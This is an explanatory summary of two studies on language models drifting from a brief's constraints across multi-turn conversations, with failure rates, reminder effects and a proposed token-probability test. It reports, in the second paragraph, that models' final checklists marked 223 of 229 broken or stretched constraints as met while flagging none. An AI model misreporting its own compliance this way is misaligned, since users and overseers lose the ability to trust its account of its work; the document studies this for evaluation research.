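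Kruthof also found when the change happened in one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The share of its proposals that did not fully meet the constraints rose from 42% after the first turn to 79% after the second and 87% after the fifth. The share did not jump like this when the user just wrote "Continue." The conversations filled at most 6.3% of the context window, so the jump has more to do with the user's requests than with the amount of text.

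Reminding the models of the brief after the second and fourth turns helped some of them. The failure rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama-3.3-70B. Five models included checklists in their final messages. These covered 229 of the constraints that the models had stretched or broken, but the models marked 223 of them as met and flagged none as a problem.

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) found a similar pattern with simpler rules, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. They tested seven models and split each conversation into two copies, asking for the rule in one and continuing with the next task in the other. When a model broke the rule in the second copy, it could still state the rule in the first 88.6% of the time. The averages imply only about 79 such failures in 875 answers, 47 of them from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but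 the rate was still 84.4% without that model. GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the models tested, although two other judges largely agreed with its ratings.

The average success rate barely changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Many of the failures at turn 12 would probably have occurred early in the conversation too, so counting broken rules late in a conversation can greatly overstate how much context a model has lost.

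A correct restatement shows that the rule is still in the context and that the model can retrieve it when asked. This rules out simple forgetting, so a longer context window or a better memory system would probably not fix the failure. But the question about the rule also directs the model's attention to it. As Kruthof notes, the test doesn't measure how much weight the rule had while the model was writing the proposal. The rule may have had little effect on the hidden states at that point, or the request for novelty may have outweighed its effect.

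Token probabilities could distinguish these explanations. Suppose a brief limits spending to \$10,000 and the model proposes a \$15,000 instrument. A researcher could feed the model the same proposal with and without the limit in the brief. If the limit lowers the probability of "\$15,000" from 0.6 to 0.3, the model was still using the limit when it proposed the instrument. If the probability stays the same, the limit had no direct effect on that choice. Both studies evaluated only the finished text, so their results don't show which happened.
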